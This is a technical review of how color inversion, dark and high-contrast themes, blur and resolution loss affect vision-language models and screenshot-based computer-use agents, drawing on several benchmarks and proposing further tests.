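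Averages over multiple-choice questions may also hide larger effects on some questions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad tests can include many questions whose answers barely change under any corruption. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) describes detailed questions, such as the color of a cup to the left of a chair, as more sensitive than a question about whether there is a cup. Most instructions to a screenshot agent are similarly detailed.

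### How much the questions depend on the image

Color inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception depends on absolute color relationships and reasoning does not. But the models also need the images less on MMMU-Pro. The average drop in score without images, which the researchers call the visual gain, was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

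Dividing the loss from a corruption by the visual gain gives the share of the image's benefit that the corruption destroys. At 100%, the model does no better with the damaged image than with no image. The shares below are approximate because they are average losses divided by average gains.

| Change | Loss on MMBench | Share of visual gain | Loss on MMMU-Pro | Share of visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
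| Color inversion | 10.1 | 22% | 1.4 | 12% |
| Grayscale | 3.2 | 7% | 0.4 | 3% |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 22% | 4.2 | 35% |
| Glass blur, weakest | 8.1 | 17% | 5.5 | 46% |

Inversion lowers scores by seven times as many points on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro, but the share of visual gain it removes is less than twice as large. Most of the contrast therefore arises because the models can answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the image. The researchers' conclusion still has some support, since inversion removes a smaller share of the gain on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, while glass blur and the vertical flip remove a larger share.

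The measure becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images, and under two corruptions it scored lower than with no image. On average, though, corruption raised its score on that set slightly. Screenshot agents rely heavily on the image, so the MMBench results are the better guide for them.

### What makes inversion harmful

Some of the drop in scores under inversion may come from correct answers being marked wrong. Inversion turns a red car cyan, so a model that answers "cyan" when asked for the car's color describes the picture correctly but gets no point.

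Saxena and colleagues do not break down the loss from inversion by type of question, but two of their other tests allow a rough estimate. Grayscale removes all color, and a channel swap changes most colors by exchanging their red, green and blue values. Each lowered the MMBench score by 3.2 points. If inversion hurt color questions about as much, those questions would account for roughly a third of its 10.1-point loss. The true share could be higher, because inversion makes a black dog look white and grayscale doesn't. The other seven points or so probably have more to do with the reversal of light and dark. That part of the loss matters more for an agent told to click "Save", which doesn't need to name a color.

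Solarization shows why it isn't enough to know that a change affects only color or brightness. It inverts only the values above a threshold, which is 200 at the weakest setting. On a white page with black text, the background turns from 255 to 0 while the text stays at 0, and the text disappears. Full inversion preserves the difference between any two values a and b:

|(255 − a) − (255 − b)| = |a − b|

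Strong darkening shrinks the differences between pixel values but rarely erases them. At a tenth of the brightness, the gap between black and white falls from 255 to about 26. A person may see only a black rectangle, but a model receives the pixel values and can still tell the two apart. This would help explain why darkening reduces performance so little. It also suggests that the contrast between an interface's text and its immediate background matters more than the overall brightness of the screen.

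### The patch explanation

Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and suggest this may be because the vision encoder has learned what typical image patches look like. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the pixels inside a patch, so it no longer resembles anything from training, while darkening and compression leave local shapes in place.

This fits some of the results well. Rotation by up to 30 degrees, shear and perspective changes alter the layout of the whole picture but keep small details mostly intact, and none of them is among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench. Two thirds of the losses above ten points on MMBench came from spatial changes and resampling, although this count includes the unexplained upsampling results.

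Other results don't fit this pattern. Inversion lowers scores by ten points even though it leaves every edge in place. The strongest shot noise also leaves the layout unchanged, but it lowered Gemma's and InternVL's scores by more than 12 points. A vertical flip keeps details sharp, but it turns text upside down and can change the correct answer to a question about which object is above another.

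The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their benchmark cannot settle it. A direct test would apply the same distortion to models with different patch sizes, or compare distortions inside patches with distortions that shift whole patches. If the explanation is right, small text that a browser draws sharply should cause fewer errors than equally small text in a shrunken screenshot, because only shrinking blurs the strokes.

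### Images full of text

MMBench's questions cover many kinds of pictures, while most screenshots are full of text. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) presents a benchmark that is closer to screenshots, called OCR-Robust. Each of its 812 questions requires a model to read text in an image (optical character recognition, or OCR) and then draw a conclusion from it, for example by adding up the amounts on a receipt.

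The first part has 482 images, including documents, street signs, receipts, handwriting and mathematical problems. The second has 330 charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Only 30 of the images are screenshots, and Cheng and colleagues do not report separate results for them. They tested 18 systems under five corruptions (glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, color shift and snow), each at three strengths.

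They describe each system with three measures besides its accuracy on clean images:

- Average retention is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones, averaged over the 15 conditions. Values above 1 count as 1.
- Worst-case retention is the lowest corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy.
- The robustness index is the cube root of clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention, so a weakness in any one of them lowers the result.

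With clean images, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 79.7% of the questions correctly in the first part and 78.2% in the second. Its worst-case retention was 0.875 in the first part and 0.624 in the second, so its accuracy under the most harmful condition was about 70% and 49%, respectively. The average retention of 0.892 in the second part does not reflect most of the drop to 49%. The robustness index for that part is the cube root of 0.782 × 0.892 × 0.624, or about 0.76.

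Across all 18 systems, Cheng and colleagues report an average worst-case retention of 0.826 for the first part and 0.676 for charts, tables and diagrams. Average retention differs much less, at about 0.94 and 0.91. So charts and tables are only slightly more fragile on average, but a few conditions hurt them badly.

One of these conditions, color shift, moves an image's red, green and blue layers three to five pixels apart, so a thin black line on a white background splits into a cyan, a magenta and a yellow one. At the highest strength, several models lost more than 40% of their accuracy on charts and tables. Despite its name, color shift doesn't change the image's color scheme, so these losses are evidence about damaged fine detail rather than about themes.

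#### Results by corruption

Cheng and colleagues chose the five corruptions from 18 candidates in a pilot with six models and 100 questions. They used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, to set the strengths so that every corruption changed the images by about the same perceived amount. VLM-RobustBench does not control for this. The table lists the average share of accuracy the models lost.

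| Corruption | Accuracy lost, relative to clean images |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.1% |
| Glass blur | 44.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 31.0% |
| Motion blur | 29.2% |
| Defocus blur | 26.9% |
| Color shift | 23.0% |
| Slight rotation | 14.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 11.9% |
| Brightness | 5.8% |
| Contrast | 4.4% |

The pilot is small, so closely ranked corruptions such as motion blur and defocus blur could easily switch places. But the top-ranked corruptions, pixelation and blur, reduced accuracy five to ten times as much as the bottom-ranked ones, darkening and lower contrast, even though the images had changed by a similar perceived amount.

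Cheng and colleagues left pixelation out of the main benchmark because even moderate settings made letters unrecognizable. That makes sense for comparing models, since no model can read illegible letters. But shrinking a screenshot can destroy small letters in the same way, so a developer should still test pixelation.

Another experiment tested GPT-5.1 on combined corruptions, using the first part of the benchmark. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. For most other pairs, the drop was close to the sum or smaller. The experiment covered only one model and one corruption strength, so it only suggests that two mild problems, such as small text and low contrast, could do more harm together than separate tests would indicate.

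*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) compares reading text with recognizing objects more directly. It applies 19 corruptions from the ImageNet-C collection to two question sets, one about text in photographs, such as signs (TextVQA-C), and one about objects (GQA-C). Saxena and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models' weak points differ from task to task. However, the text is in photographs rather than screenshots, and letters on a shop sign are usually larger than those in a software menu.

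### Pale, small and light-on-dark text

The closest evidence on pale text comes from *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026). In one experiment, models read a single word at varying levels of contrast with its background. Accuracy rose from low to high within a fairly narrow range of contrast, and that range differed between models and font sizes. This could explain why lower contrast has a small effect in OCR-Robust even though models fail on real interfaces with pale text. Halving the contrast may not affect how well models read black text, but it can make text that is already gray unreadable.

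Models can also fail while text is still readable. Several models in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* relied more on passages that stood out and chose misleading answers more often as contrast fell. An agent might similarly click a bold button instead of the pale one it needs, but the experiment tested answers to questions about text, not clicks.

Text size and lettering style also matter. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions given as ordinary text with their accuracy on the same questions given as images of that text. The gap grew markedly for most models with very small fonts (the smallest was 9 points) and brush-style lettering. Cleaner lettering closed much of the gap for many models, but several kept a large gap even under standard settings, so poor legibility explains only part of it.

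None of these tests isolates the effect of light text on a dark background. A proper comparison would keep the font, size and contrast the same and change only which color is lighter. Color inversion does this for text on a plain background, but in the VLM-RobustBench results it also changes every photograph and diagram, so it is unknown how much of the ten-point loss comes from text.

### When language knowledge can repair a word

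A blurred letter doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because a model can combine its shape with what it knows about language. In an idealized form,

P(word given image and context) ∝ P(image given word) × P(word given context)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor describes how well a word fits the blurred shape, and the second how likely that word is in this place. Models don't necessarily calculate anything like this, but the formula shows when repair is possible.

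A blurred label on a button at the bottom of a form might fit "Save" and "Sale" equally well. If "Save" is 99 times as likely in that place, the model should choose it with 99% confidence. But if two files are called "report_3.pdf" and "report_8.pdf" and the digit is blurred, the context favors neither, so the model has to guess. Longer strings are also more likely to contain an error. If a model reads each digit correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets an eight-digit account number right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

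The results for charts and tables fit this pattern, because a misread number usually can't be detected from the surrounding words and then makes the calculation wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest a more general reason, that charts and tables depend on fine visual detail. Their data can't distinguish between these two explanations, since receipts also contain many numbers.

In the same paper, GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions without seeing the images. Some questions already contained all the necessary numbers, and others had clues from which the model could infer the answer, such as the currency abbreviation "RM", which points to Malaysia. An agent looking for the one file whose name ends in 8 has no similar clues, so it has to read the file names in the screenshot.

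Step-by-step reasoning didn't make Qwen3-VL-8B less dependent on clear images either. When Cheng and colleagues asked the model to reason before answering questions on charts, tables and diagrams, its accuracy on clean images rose from 49% to 76%, but its worst-case retention (the share of clean accuracy it kept in its worst condition) fell from 0.632 to 0.594. Its accuracy in that condition still rose from 31% to about 45%.

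An agent often has an easier task than a model that must transcribe a word, because the instruction names the target and the agent only has to tell it apart from the other elements on the screen. Even a badly blurred "Cancel" is easy to distinguish from "OK" by its length. The difficulty therefore depends as much on the most similar alternative as on the word itself. Corruption should cause the most errors in toolbars full of unlabeled icons and folders full of numbered files. Language knowledge can also mislead an agent. If a file is called "Sale", the agent may misread it as the likelier word "Save" and overlook it.

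### Predictions for interfaces

These results suggest which changes should hurt a screenshot agent more, but not how many points it would lose. Most of the tests used multiple choice, where a model can guess correctly by chance, and none measured clicks. The tests also didn't cover pages whose layout changes when a user zooms in.

A fair test of the predictions below would test the same agent on the same targets and update each target's box whenever the target moves. Wang and colleagues found that 70% zoom did more net harm than a style change, which points toward the first prediction, but both changes could also move elements.

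| | Prediction | Basis | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost resolution lowers the hit rate more than a color theme that keeps text contrast high. | Pixelation and blur did far more harm than brightness and contrast in OCR-Robust. | The theme costs as much or more for most models. |
| 2 | JPEG compression and darkening of the whole screen cost little as long as small text stays distinct from its background. | Both did little harm in VLM-RobustBench. | Hit rates fall clearly while the text remains distinct. |
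| 3 | As text grows paler, the hit rate holds steady and then drops steeply. Small text reaches this point earlier. | Reading accuracy changed within a narrow range of contrast. The part about small text is an inference. | The hit rate declines evenly, or text size makes no difference. |
| 4 | Inverting a screenshot costs more than turning it gray. | Inversion cost three times as much as grayscale on MMBench. | Grayscale costs as much or more. |
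| 5 | A dark theme made by designers costs less than an inverted light theme. | Models may cope better with what is common in their training data, but this explanation is untested. | Both cost about the same, or the designed theme costs more. |
| 6 | At equal letter height, text in a shrunken screenshot causes more misses than text the software draws small. | This follows from the untested patch explanation. | Both kinds of small text cause equally many misses. |
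| 7 | Lost detail hurts most when a digit, a file name or a lone label identifies the target. | Context cannot repair these, and charts and tables had the worst losses in OCR-Robust. | Targets with familiar wording suffer just as much. |
| 8 | The amount of visible change is a poor guide to harm. | Weak glass blur did more harm than severe darkening in VLM-RobustBench. | Ranking interface changes by visible difference closely matches their ranking by lost hits. |

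## Color inversion, dark mode and high-contrast themes

Color inversion, dark themes and high-contrast themes can all put light text on a dark background. But each treats photographs, icons, borders and colored buttons differently, so a screenshot agent gets three quite different images of the same screen. Good evidence on one setting may therefore be of little use in judging the other two.

### What each setting does to the screen

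Color inversion flips the colors of the finished screen image. White turns black, blue turns orange, and a face in a photograph looks like a film negative. Plain inversion uses no information about what is on the screen, so it turns an already dark interface light. Some systems also offer a variant designed to leave photographs unchanged.

In a dark theme, designers choose colors separately for elements such as the background, text and accents. They often use dark gray instead of black, and usually leave photographs unchanged. Developers can miss an element when they apply these colors. If a page's background changes from white to dark gray (#121212) but one heading keeps its old near-black color, the heading becomes almost invisible. Inversion can't cause this error because it changes text and background together.

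A high-contrast theme replaces the page's colors with a small palette, which users can often edit. Windows calls these contrast themes, and web browsers apply them through a mode called forced colors. The palette has one color for the page background, one for text, one for links and a few more for buttons, selected items and disabled text. Shadows disappear, and borders often mark the edges that shadows or colored fills showed before. If a developer has built a button from a generic page element and painted it blue, the browser doesn't treat it as a button and may remove the blue, leaving what looks like plain text.

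| | Color inversion | Dark theme | High-contrast theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the colors | One formula for all pixels | Designers' choice for each element | A small system palette |
| Photographs | Inverted | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Borders and shadows | Same shapes in new colors | May change | More borders, fewer shadows |
| Typical problem | A red warning turns turquoise | A forgotten element stays dark on dark | A painted button looks like plain text |

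Text is usually easy to read in a high-contrast theme, so the greater risk is that an agent will misidentify an element or its state. For example, a selected tab that is normally marked by a pale blue fill may look like its neighbors.

### How inversion affects contrast

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, W3C's standard for accessible web content, measure the contrast between two colors as a ratio. The calculation starts with each color's red, green and blue values, divided by 255. Screen values aren't proportional to the light a screen gives off, so each result c needs a conversion:

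c / 12.92 if c is at most 0.04045, and otherwise ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The converted values R, G and B give the color's relative luminance, which is 0 for black and 1 for white:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Green counts most because human eyes are most sensitive to it. The contrast ratio compares the lighter color, L₁, with the darker one, L₂:

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

The contrast ratio runs from 1 for identical colors to 21 for black and white. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text.

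For example, inverting the default colors of the calendar in OpenApps, the test environment built by Ullrich and colleagues, leaves the text practically as readable as before. The text is #212529, a near-black with a luminance of about 0.018, so its contrast ratio on a white background is 1.05 / 0.068, or about 15.4. Inversion turns the text light gray, with a luminance of about 0.705, and the background black, which makes the ratio 0.755 / 0.05, or about 15.1.

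The main color for buttons is #1095c1, a medium blue with a luminance of about 0.255. A white label on it has a ratio of only 1.05 / 0.305, about 3.4, which is below the guideline for ordinary text. After inversion the label is black and the button orange, with a luminance of about 0.290, so the ratio rises to 0.340 / 0.05, or 6.8. The same calculation for the calendar's other colors gives:

| Element | Default colors | Ratio | After inversion | Ratio |
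|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Near-black on white | 15.4 | Light gray on black | 15.1 |
| Secondary text | Gray (#6c757d) on white | 4.7 | Warm gray on black | 6.2 |
| Error message | Red (#dc3545) on white | 4.5 | Turquoise on black | 10.2 |
| Button label | White on blue (#1095c1) | 3.4 | Black on orange | 6.8 |
| Border | Pale gray (#ced4da) on white | 1.5 | Very dark brown on black | 1.5 |

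None of these pairs loses much contrast, and three gain substantially. The gains arise because many colors that look medium-bright contrast more with black than with white. This is true of any color with a luminance above about 0.18, where the two ratios are equal and (L + 0.05)² = 1.05 × 0.05. Inversion can also halve contrast. Since inverting twice restores the original, the contrast of black labels on orange buttons in a dark interface would fall from 6.8 to 3.4.

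Lower text contrast is therefore unlikely to be the main reason inversion hurts a model on an ordinary light page. The 10.1 points that vision-language models lost on inverted images in tests by Saxena and colleagues probably have other causes, such as photographs that look unfamiliar or colors that no longer mean the same thing. The second problem affects anything on a screen that is marked by color. An error message that inversion turns from red to turquoise is still legible, but an agent that has learned to associate errors with red may miss it.

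Color inversion can also make a user's instructions fail to match the screenshot. If a system inverts the display but not the screenshot, the user may ask for "the orange button" while the agent receives an image with a blue one.

Contrast drops far more when a developer forgets to restyle an element for a dark theme. The calendar's near-black text on a #121212 background has a contrast ratio of about 1.2, so even a person would struggle to see it. The ratio is based on human vision, however, and a model may find some low-contrast pairs easier or harder to read than a person would.

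### Task success in OpenApps' dark theme

OpenApps is the most detailed published test of themes with a screenshot-only agent. It has six small web applications: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. Ullrich and colleagues gave agents 15 simple tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or removing a saved place from the map. They compared the default light theme with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a version in Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. All six applications changed theme together, while their content and the wording of the instructions stayed the same.

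The researchers used three random seeds per task, meaning three runs in which the agent's random choices could differ. Including tests of altered content, such as German text and misleading descriptions, they ran more than 10,000 evaluations. They describe seven agents, but their results by theme cover six:

| Agent | Input | Default | Dark | Black and white | Brush Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
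| GPT-4o | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Screenshot only | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

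The scores are average success rates. UI-TARS scored 36 percentage points lower in the dark theme, losing almost 90% of its successes. Four other agents' scores dropped much less, and GPT-4o's rose slightly.

If each score rests on 45 independent runs (15 tasks with three seeds each), the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is roughly 9 points for Claude and 8 for UI-TARS. Claude's loss of 6 points and GPT-4o's gain of 3 are well within that range, and Kimi-VL's loss of 9 is only slightly more than its own standard error. The loss for UI-TARS is more than four times its standard error. Repeated runs of one task aren't really independent, and the number of runs seems to have varied, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large.

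The black-and-white theme and the difficult font barely affected UI-TARS, so the agent doesn't fail whenever a page looks unusual, and it doesn't seem to depend on colored controls. In another experiment, Ullrich and colleagues asked the agent to add items to the to-do list under three popular color palettes, and it succeeded every time. However, the sample was small, and such results vary easily. In the same experiment, success fell to 0.33 with Roboto, a plain and very common font.

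#### What UI-TARS did wrong

In the dark theme, UI-TARS opened an application irrelevant to the task in 50% of runs, compared with 5% in the default theme. Many of its failures therefore began with choosing the wrong application, before it reached the button or text field the task required. It also repeated actions more often. No other agent showed a comparable increase in opening irrelevant applications. Kimi-VL's rate rose from 25% to 30%, and LLaVA's fell.

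UI-TARS issued fewer invalid commands in the dark theme, 0.71 per run instead of 2.12, but this probably isn't an improvement. One of its most common invalid commands was "finished()", which the agent uses to report that it has completed a task but which the test environment doesn't accept. The drop may only mean that the agent reported completing tasks less often.

The starkest example is a map task, removing a saved place. UI-TARS succeeded in 93% of runs in the default theme, in all runs with black and white or the Brush Script font, and in none in the dark theme. Ullrich and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-VL could also struggle with this task in the dark theme. The theme may have made one control on the map hard to see, but that would affect only one of the 15 tasks and lower the average by at most 7 points, so it can't explain the whole loss.

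#### Did the accessibility tree protect the other agents?

The tree could explain the stability of GPT-4o and Claude. The best check is to run the same model with and without it, as Ullrich and colleagues did with GPT-4o on tasks such as opening a page, adding a to-do item and making a calendar entry. In both themes, GPT-4o completed all of the tasks with the tree and 11% from screenshots alone.

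The test shows how much GPT-4o relied on the tree for these tasks. It can't show whether the tree protected the model from the dark theme, because a score of 11% can hardly fall further. UI-TARS, by comparison, scored 0.67 in the default theme and zero in the dark theme on the same tasks. Settling the question would require testing a model that works well from screenshots alone and can also read the tree. Newer general-purpose models are better candidates than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

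### Why low contrast is a weak explanation

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that lower contrast in the dark theme could have caused UI-TARS's losses. They print the default colors but not those of the dark theme. Since the code is public, other researchers could calculate the dark theme's contrast ratios with the formula above. The paper also contains evidence against this explanation, because its authors ran UI-TARS at three screen resolutions:

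| Resolution | Default | Dark | Black and white | Brush Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1280 × 720 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 480 × 320 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The dark theme lowered the score by 63 points at 1920 by 1080, but by only 2 at 1280 by 720 and 1 at 480 by 320. The theme has the same text and background colors at every resolution, and thin letters lose contrast if a program shrinks the image. If low contrast alone caused the drop, the drop should therefore have been at least as large at the two lower resolutions. Low contrast may still have contributed at 1920 by 1080, but only together with something else specific to that size.

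That could be the amount of empty space. A larger browser window normally keeps letters at the same height in pixels and spreads the page out, so the model receives an image that is mostly background, with small blocks of text far apart. Empty space alone did not prevent UI-TARS from getting its best default score at the largest size. The explanation therefore works only if the model handles large light areas better than large dark ones, for example because it was trained mostly on light pages.

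Simpler agents can become dependent on one background. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users* (2026), agents learned pointing and tracking tasks by trial and error. Those trained on a black background performed well but failed after even minor changes in luminance. They may have learned to treat every pixel that wasn't black as an object. The study recommends training with medium luminance instead. These agents are only an analogy for UI-TARS, which learned from millions of varied screenshots and is unlikely to use such a crude rule.

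A technical fault could also explain the low score. Eleven of the twelve combinations in the table score between 0.42 and 0.76, and one scores 0.06. A page that loads incorrectly in one configuration would produce the same pattern. The dark theme also did badly in the main comparison and in the experiment with GPT-4o, which makes a fault less likely, although all three may have used the same faulty setup. Checking the screenshots from failed runs could rule out a fault.

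The two sets of results also differ for the default theme. UI-TARS scored 0.41 in the main comparison but 0.48, 0.63 and 0.69 in the resolution test. For one of their charts, the researchers left out tasks that an agent never completed. UI-TARS had at most four such tasks, so leaving them out would raise 0.41 to at most 0.41 × 15 / 11, or about 0.56. That is still below the scores at the two higher resolutions. The resolution test probably differed in some other way, such as its choice of tasks, so comparisons within each table are safer than comparisons between them.

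For developers, the interaction between theme and resolution matters more than either average. A team that tested UI-TARS in the dark theme at 1280 by 720 would have found nothing wrong and then seen it fail on a larger screen. The result also complicates the prediction that losing resolution does more harm than changing the color theme. In the default theme, going from 1920 by 1080 to 1280 by 720 lowered UI-TARS's score by 6 points, about a tenth of the drop the dark theme caused at the larger size. At 1280 by 720, going down to 480 by 320 lowered the score by 15 points, while switching to the dark theme lowered it by only 2.

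### Themes when the targets are already marked

A second theme study, *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026), got a much more reassuring result, but its agents had more help. It presents Affora, a set of rules and ready-made components for interfaces that both people and agents can use. The main idea is that designers can freely vary an interface's look as long as the underlying code clearly identifies the controls, their names and their current state.

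Gao tested five interface components in sixteen themes and six types of layout, keeping the components' code structure constant. Agents that read the page's code completed 99.5% of the tasks, the same as with the browser's native controls. Agents that worked from images completed 92%, compared with 94% with native controls. Both kinds of agent succeeded in every run of the tests that combined extreme themes with different layouts.

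Another experiment varied individual visual properties in five steps, from designs that contradict familiar conventions to designs that reinforce them. For example, a button might range from looking flat to looking clearly like a button. The success rate stayed between 98.7% and 99.8% and did not rise steadily as the cues became clearer.

These agents had a major advantage over UI-TARS, however. Gao points out that even the agent that received images in this last experiment also received a list of possible targets. Given such a list, an agent only has to pick the target that matches the instruction from a few candidates. It doesn't have to recognize a dark rectangle on a dark page as a button or work out the coordinates of its center. Gao therefore warns against applying the result to agents that locate targets from pixels alone.

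The two studies are compatible if a theme mainly makes controls harder to find and has little effect on choosing between them. This fits the OpenApps results for GPT-4o and Claude, which could also choose from a list of elements. But it doesn't explain why UI-TARS managed the dark theme at lower resolutions, and the two studies used different interfaces, so this remains a hypothesis. An easy test would be to run one agent on the same dark pages with and without marked targets.

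For agents with such lists, other aspects of an interface matter more than its theme. When Gao built the same interactive components with standard HTML and with eight popular software libraries, a mid-sized model's success rate ranged from 68.3% to 91%. The libraries with lower success rates often failed to expose a control's state or hid choices until the user clicked something.

### Other tests that change colors

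GUI-Perturbed, the test by Wang and colleagues, also restyled web pages and included UI-TARS-1.5. The styles came from design trends such as neobrutalism, which uses heavy outlines and loud colors, and glassmorphism, which uses translucent panels. The researchers mention dark mode as one of the everyday variations that motivated their work, but they did not test it as a separate condition. They also acknowledge that some of their pages look unlike anything a real company would publish.

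UI-TARS lost 2.4 points when instructions named the target directly and 1.0 when they described it by its neighbor, and none of its four comparisons was statistically significant. Even if a task took four clicks and each became 2.4 points less reliable, the success rate would fall by only about seven points. The dark theme in OpenApps must therefore have caused a problem that random restyling usually doesn't. This is another reason not to treat "a change of style" as a single kind of change with a typical effect.

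#### Colors that attract clicks

Wang and colleagues cite *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that visual properties with no bearing on meaning affect agents disproportionately. Yu, Yu and colleagues changed the appearance of a single item on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. They tested four agents that worked from screenshots and could scroll through the page, then click the item they wanted. They ran 50 trials for each of 48 variants and counted how often each agent picked the altered item.

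A strongly colored background raised the item's share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average. For OpenAI's computer-use agent, the share was 36.4% with the original design, 49.6% with an orange background and 48.4% with a blue one. The exact color made almost no difference to this agent as long as the item stood out. Changing the text color had no consistent effect across agents and websites.

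These results concern preference, since no hotel or pair of headphones was the correct answer and a change in clicks was therefore not an error. An agent that chooses an orange hotel listing more often might still find the "Save" button on an orange page every time. The study offers only limited support for Wang and colleagues' broader claim, because some visual changes had strong effects and others had almost none.

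The results from Yu and colleagues suggest a risk for themes. If a dark theme dims a page but leaves one advertisement bright, that advertisement stands out much more than before. Photographs could stand out in the same way in a forced-colors theme, where they keep their colors while everything around them uses a small palette. An agent with a vague instruction, such as "find me a good hotel", may then select a different item. Yu and colleagues changed one item at a time, so they did not test themes that recolor the whole page.

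#### Dark themes on phones

Two mobile benchmarks come closer to everyday settings. *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations* (2024) introduced B-MoCA, which has 131 Android tasks and varies icon position, font size, wallpaper, language and device type. A new wallpaper changes the colors behind the home screen icons, but not the colors within applications. The list of variations doesn't include a dark theme.

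*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested four variants of each of 20 Android tasks: instructions in Chinese, reworded English instructions, a dark theme and a tablet in landscape format. The paper reports that even the strongest agents had near-zero success under such variations. This result covers language and layout as well as color, so it doesn't show how much the dark theme hurt performance. The tasks are also hard in their original form. Average success was about 50 points lower than on AndroidWorld, the older benchmark whose software VenusBench-Mobile builds on.

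Twenty tasks are also too few to detect anything but a large effect. If each task runs once per theme, the agent would have to fail at least six tasks in the dark theme that it completed in the light theme, with no changes in the other direction, to reach significance in McNemar's test. An agent that completes only five of the 20 in the light theme can't lose six, so its loss could never be significant. Repeated runs would give a more precise estimate for these tasks, but a broader conclusion would need more tasks.

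Newer robustness tests mostly cover other problems. In *RealGUINoise*, the four visual disturbances on phones are overlays, larger or smaller fonts, a rotated screen and promotional banners. According to *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, existing studies concentrate on artificial or temporary changes and neglect conditions that persist for a particular user. A dark theme is such a condition because many people leave it on, so an agent that fails on dark themes will keep failing for those users.

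### The gap for high-contrast themes

There seems to be no published test of a screenshot-only agent in a high-contrast or forced-colors theme, although a literature search may have missed one. People often use these themes because they can't read the standard colors, and some of them could benefit greatly from an agent that operates software for them.

Evidence from other themes allows only a guess about how agents would handle forced colors. The black-and-white theme in OpenApps is probably the closest comparison, and UI-TARS lost at most 11 points under it at any resolution. But Ullrich and colleagues don't describe it as an accessibility theme, and it only restricts the palette. Forced colors also remove fills, add borders and may hide icons drawn as dark shapes on a transparent background, and these changes to controls are more worrying. Gao's results suggest that an agent with marked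 targets would cope well with all of them, but an agent that has to find a button by sight after its fill is gone might not.

A good test would compare several versions of the same pages, so that each comparison isolates a different cause:

| Version of the page | What a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|
| Original light theme | The baseline for the other versions |
| Grayscale screenshot | A loss from the baseline would show reliance on color |
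| Inverted screenshot | An extra loss compared with grayscale would point to the reversal of light and dark or to misleading colors |
| Inverted screenshot with hues shifted back | Blue buttons stay roughly blue, so a remaining loss would point to the reversal of light and dark |
| The site's own dark theme | A smaller loss than with inversion would suggest that designers' choices help |
| Forced colors | A loss despite high text contrast would suggest that lost fills and extra borders matter |

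Researchers should run each version at two or more resolutions, given what happened to UI-TARS. Only the dark and forced-colors versions need new bounding boxes, because an added border or a different icon can shift elements by a few pixels. Researchers should also record the contrast ratio of each target's label so they can test the low-contrast explanation directly.

Such a test would need little new software. Playwright, the browser-control program that GUI-Perturbed uses, can load a page in its dark theme or turn on forced colors. Checking the pages by hand would take longer, since some sites have no dark theme and others leave a heading in its light-theme color.

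## Blur, lost resolution, zoom and text size

"Scaling" can refer to four changes. A developer's program can shrink the captured image, a user can change the browser zoom or just the text size, and the operating system can enlarge everything through display scaling. Corruption tests simulate only the first, so their results apply to the other three only to the extent that those resemble shrinking the image.

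### Four kinds of scaling

Suppose a web page fills a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. Its "Save" button is 80 pixels wide and 30 high, centered at (1440, 540), which is 75% of the way across the image and 50% of the way down. If a program shrinks the screenshot to 960 by 540, the button's center moves to (720, 270), still 75% across and 50% down. Everything else on the page also keeps its relative position, and no new content appears.

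At 70% browser zoom, the image still has 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the button measures only 56 by 21. Its new position depends on how the page places it:

| Placement of the button | New center | Relative position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance from the left edge | (1008, 378) | 53% across, 35% down |
| In a column centered in the window | (1296, 378) | 68% across, 35% down |
| Fixed distance from the right edge | (1584, 378) | 83% across, 35% down |
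| Fixed distance from the right and bottom edges | (1584, 702) | 83% across, 65% down |

The first three rows assume that nothing above the button wraps differently. The window now shows 2,743 by 1,543 units of the page, about twice the area it showed before. The newly visible part may contain another button that looks like "Save".

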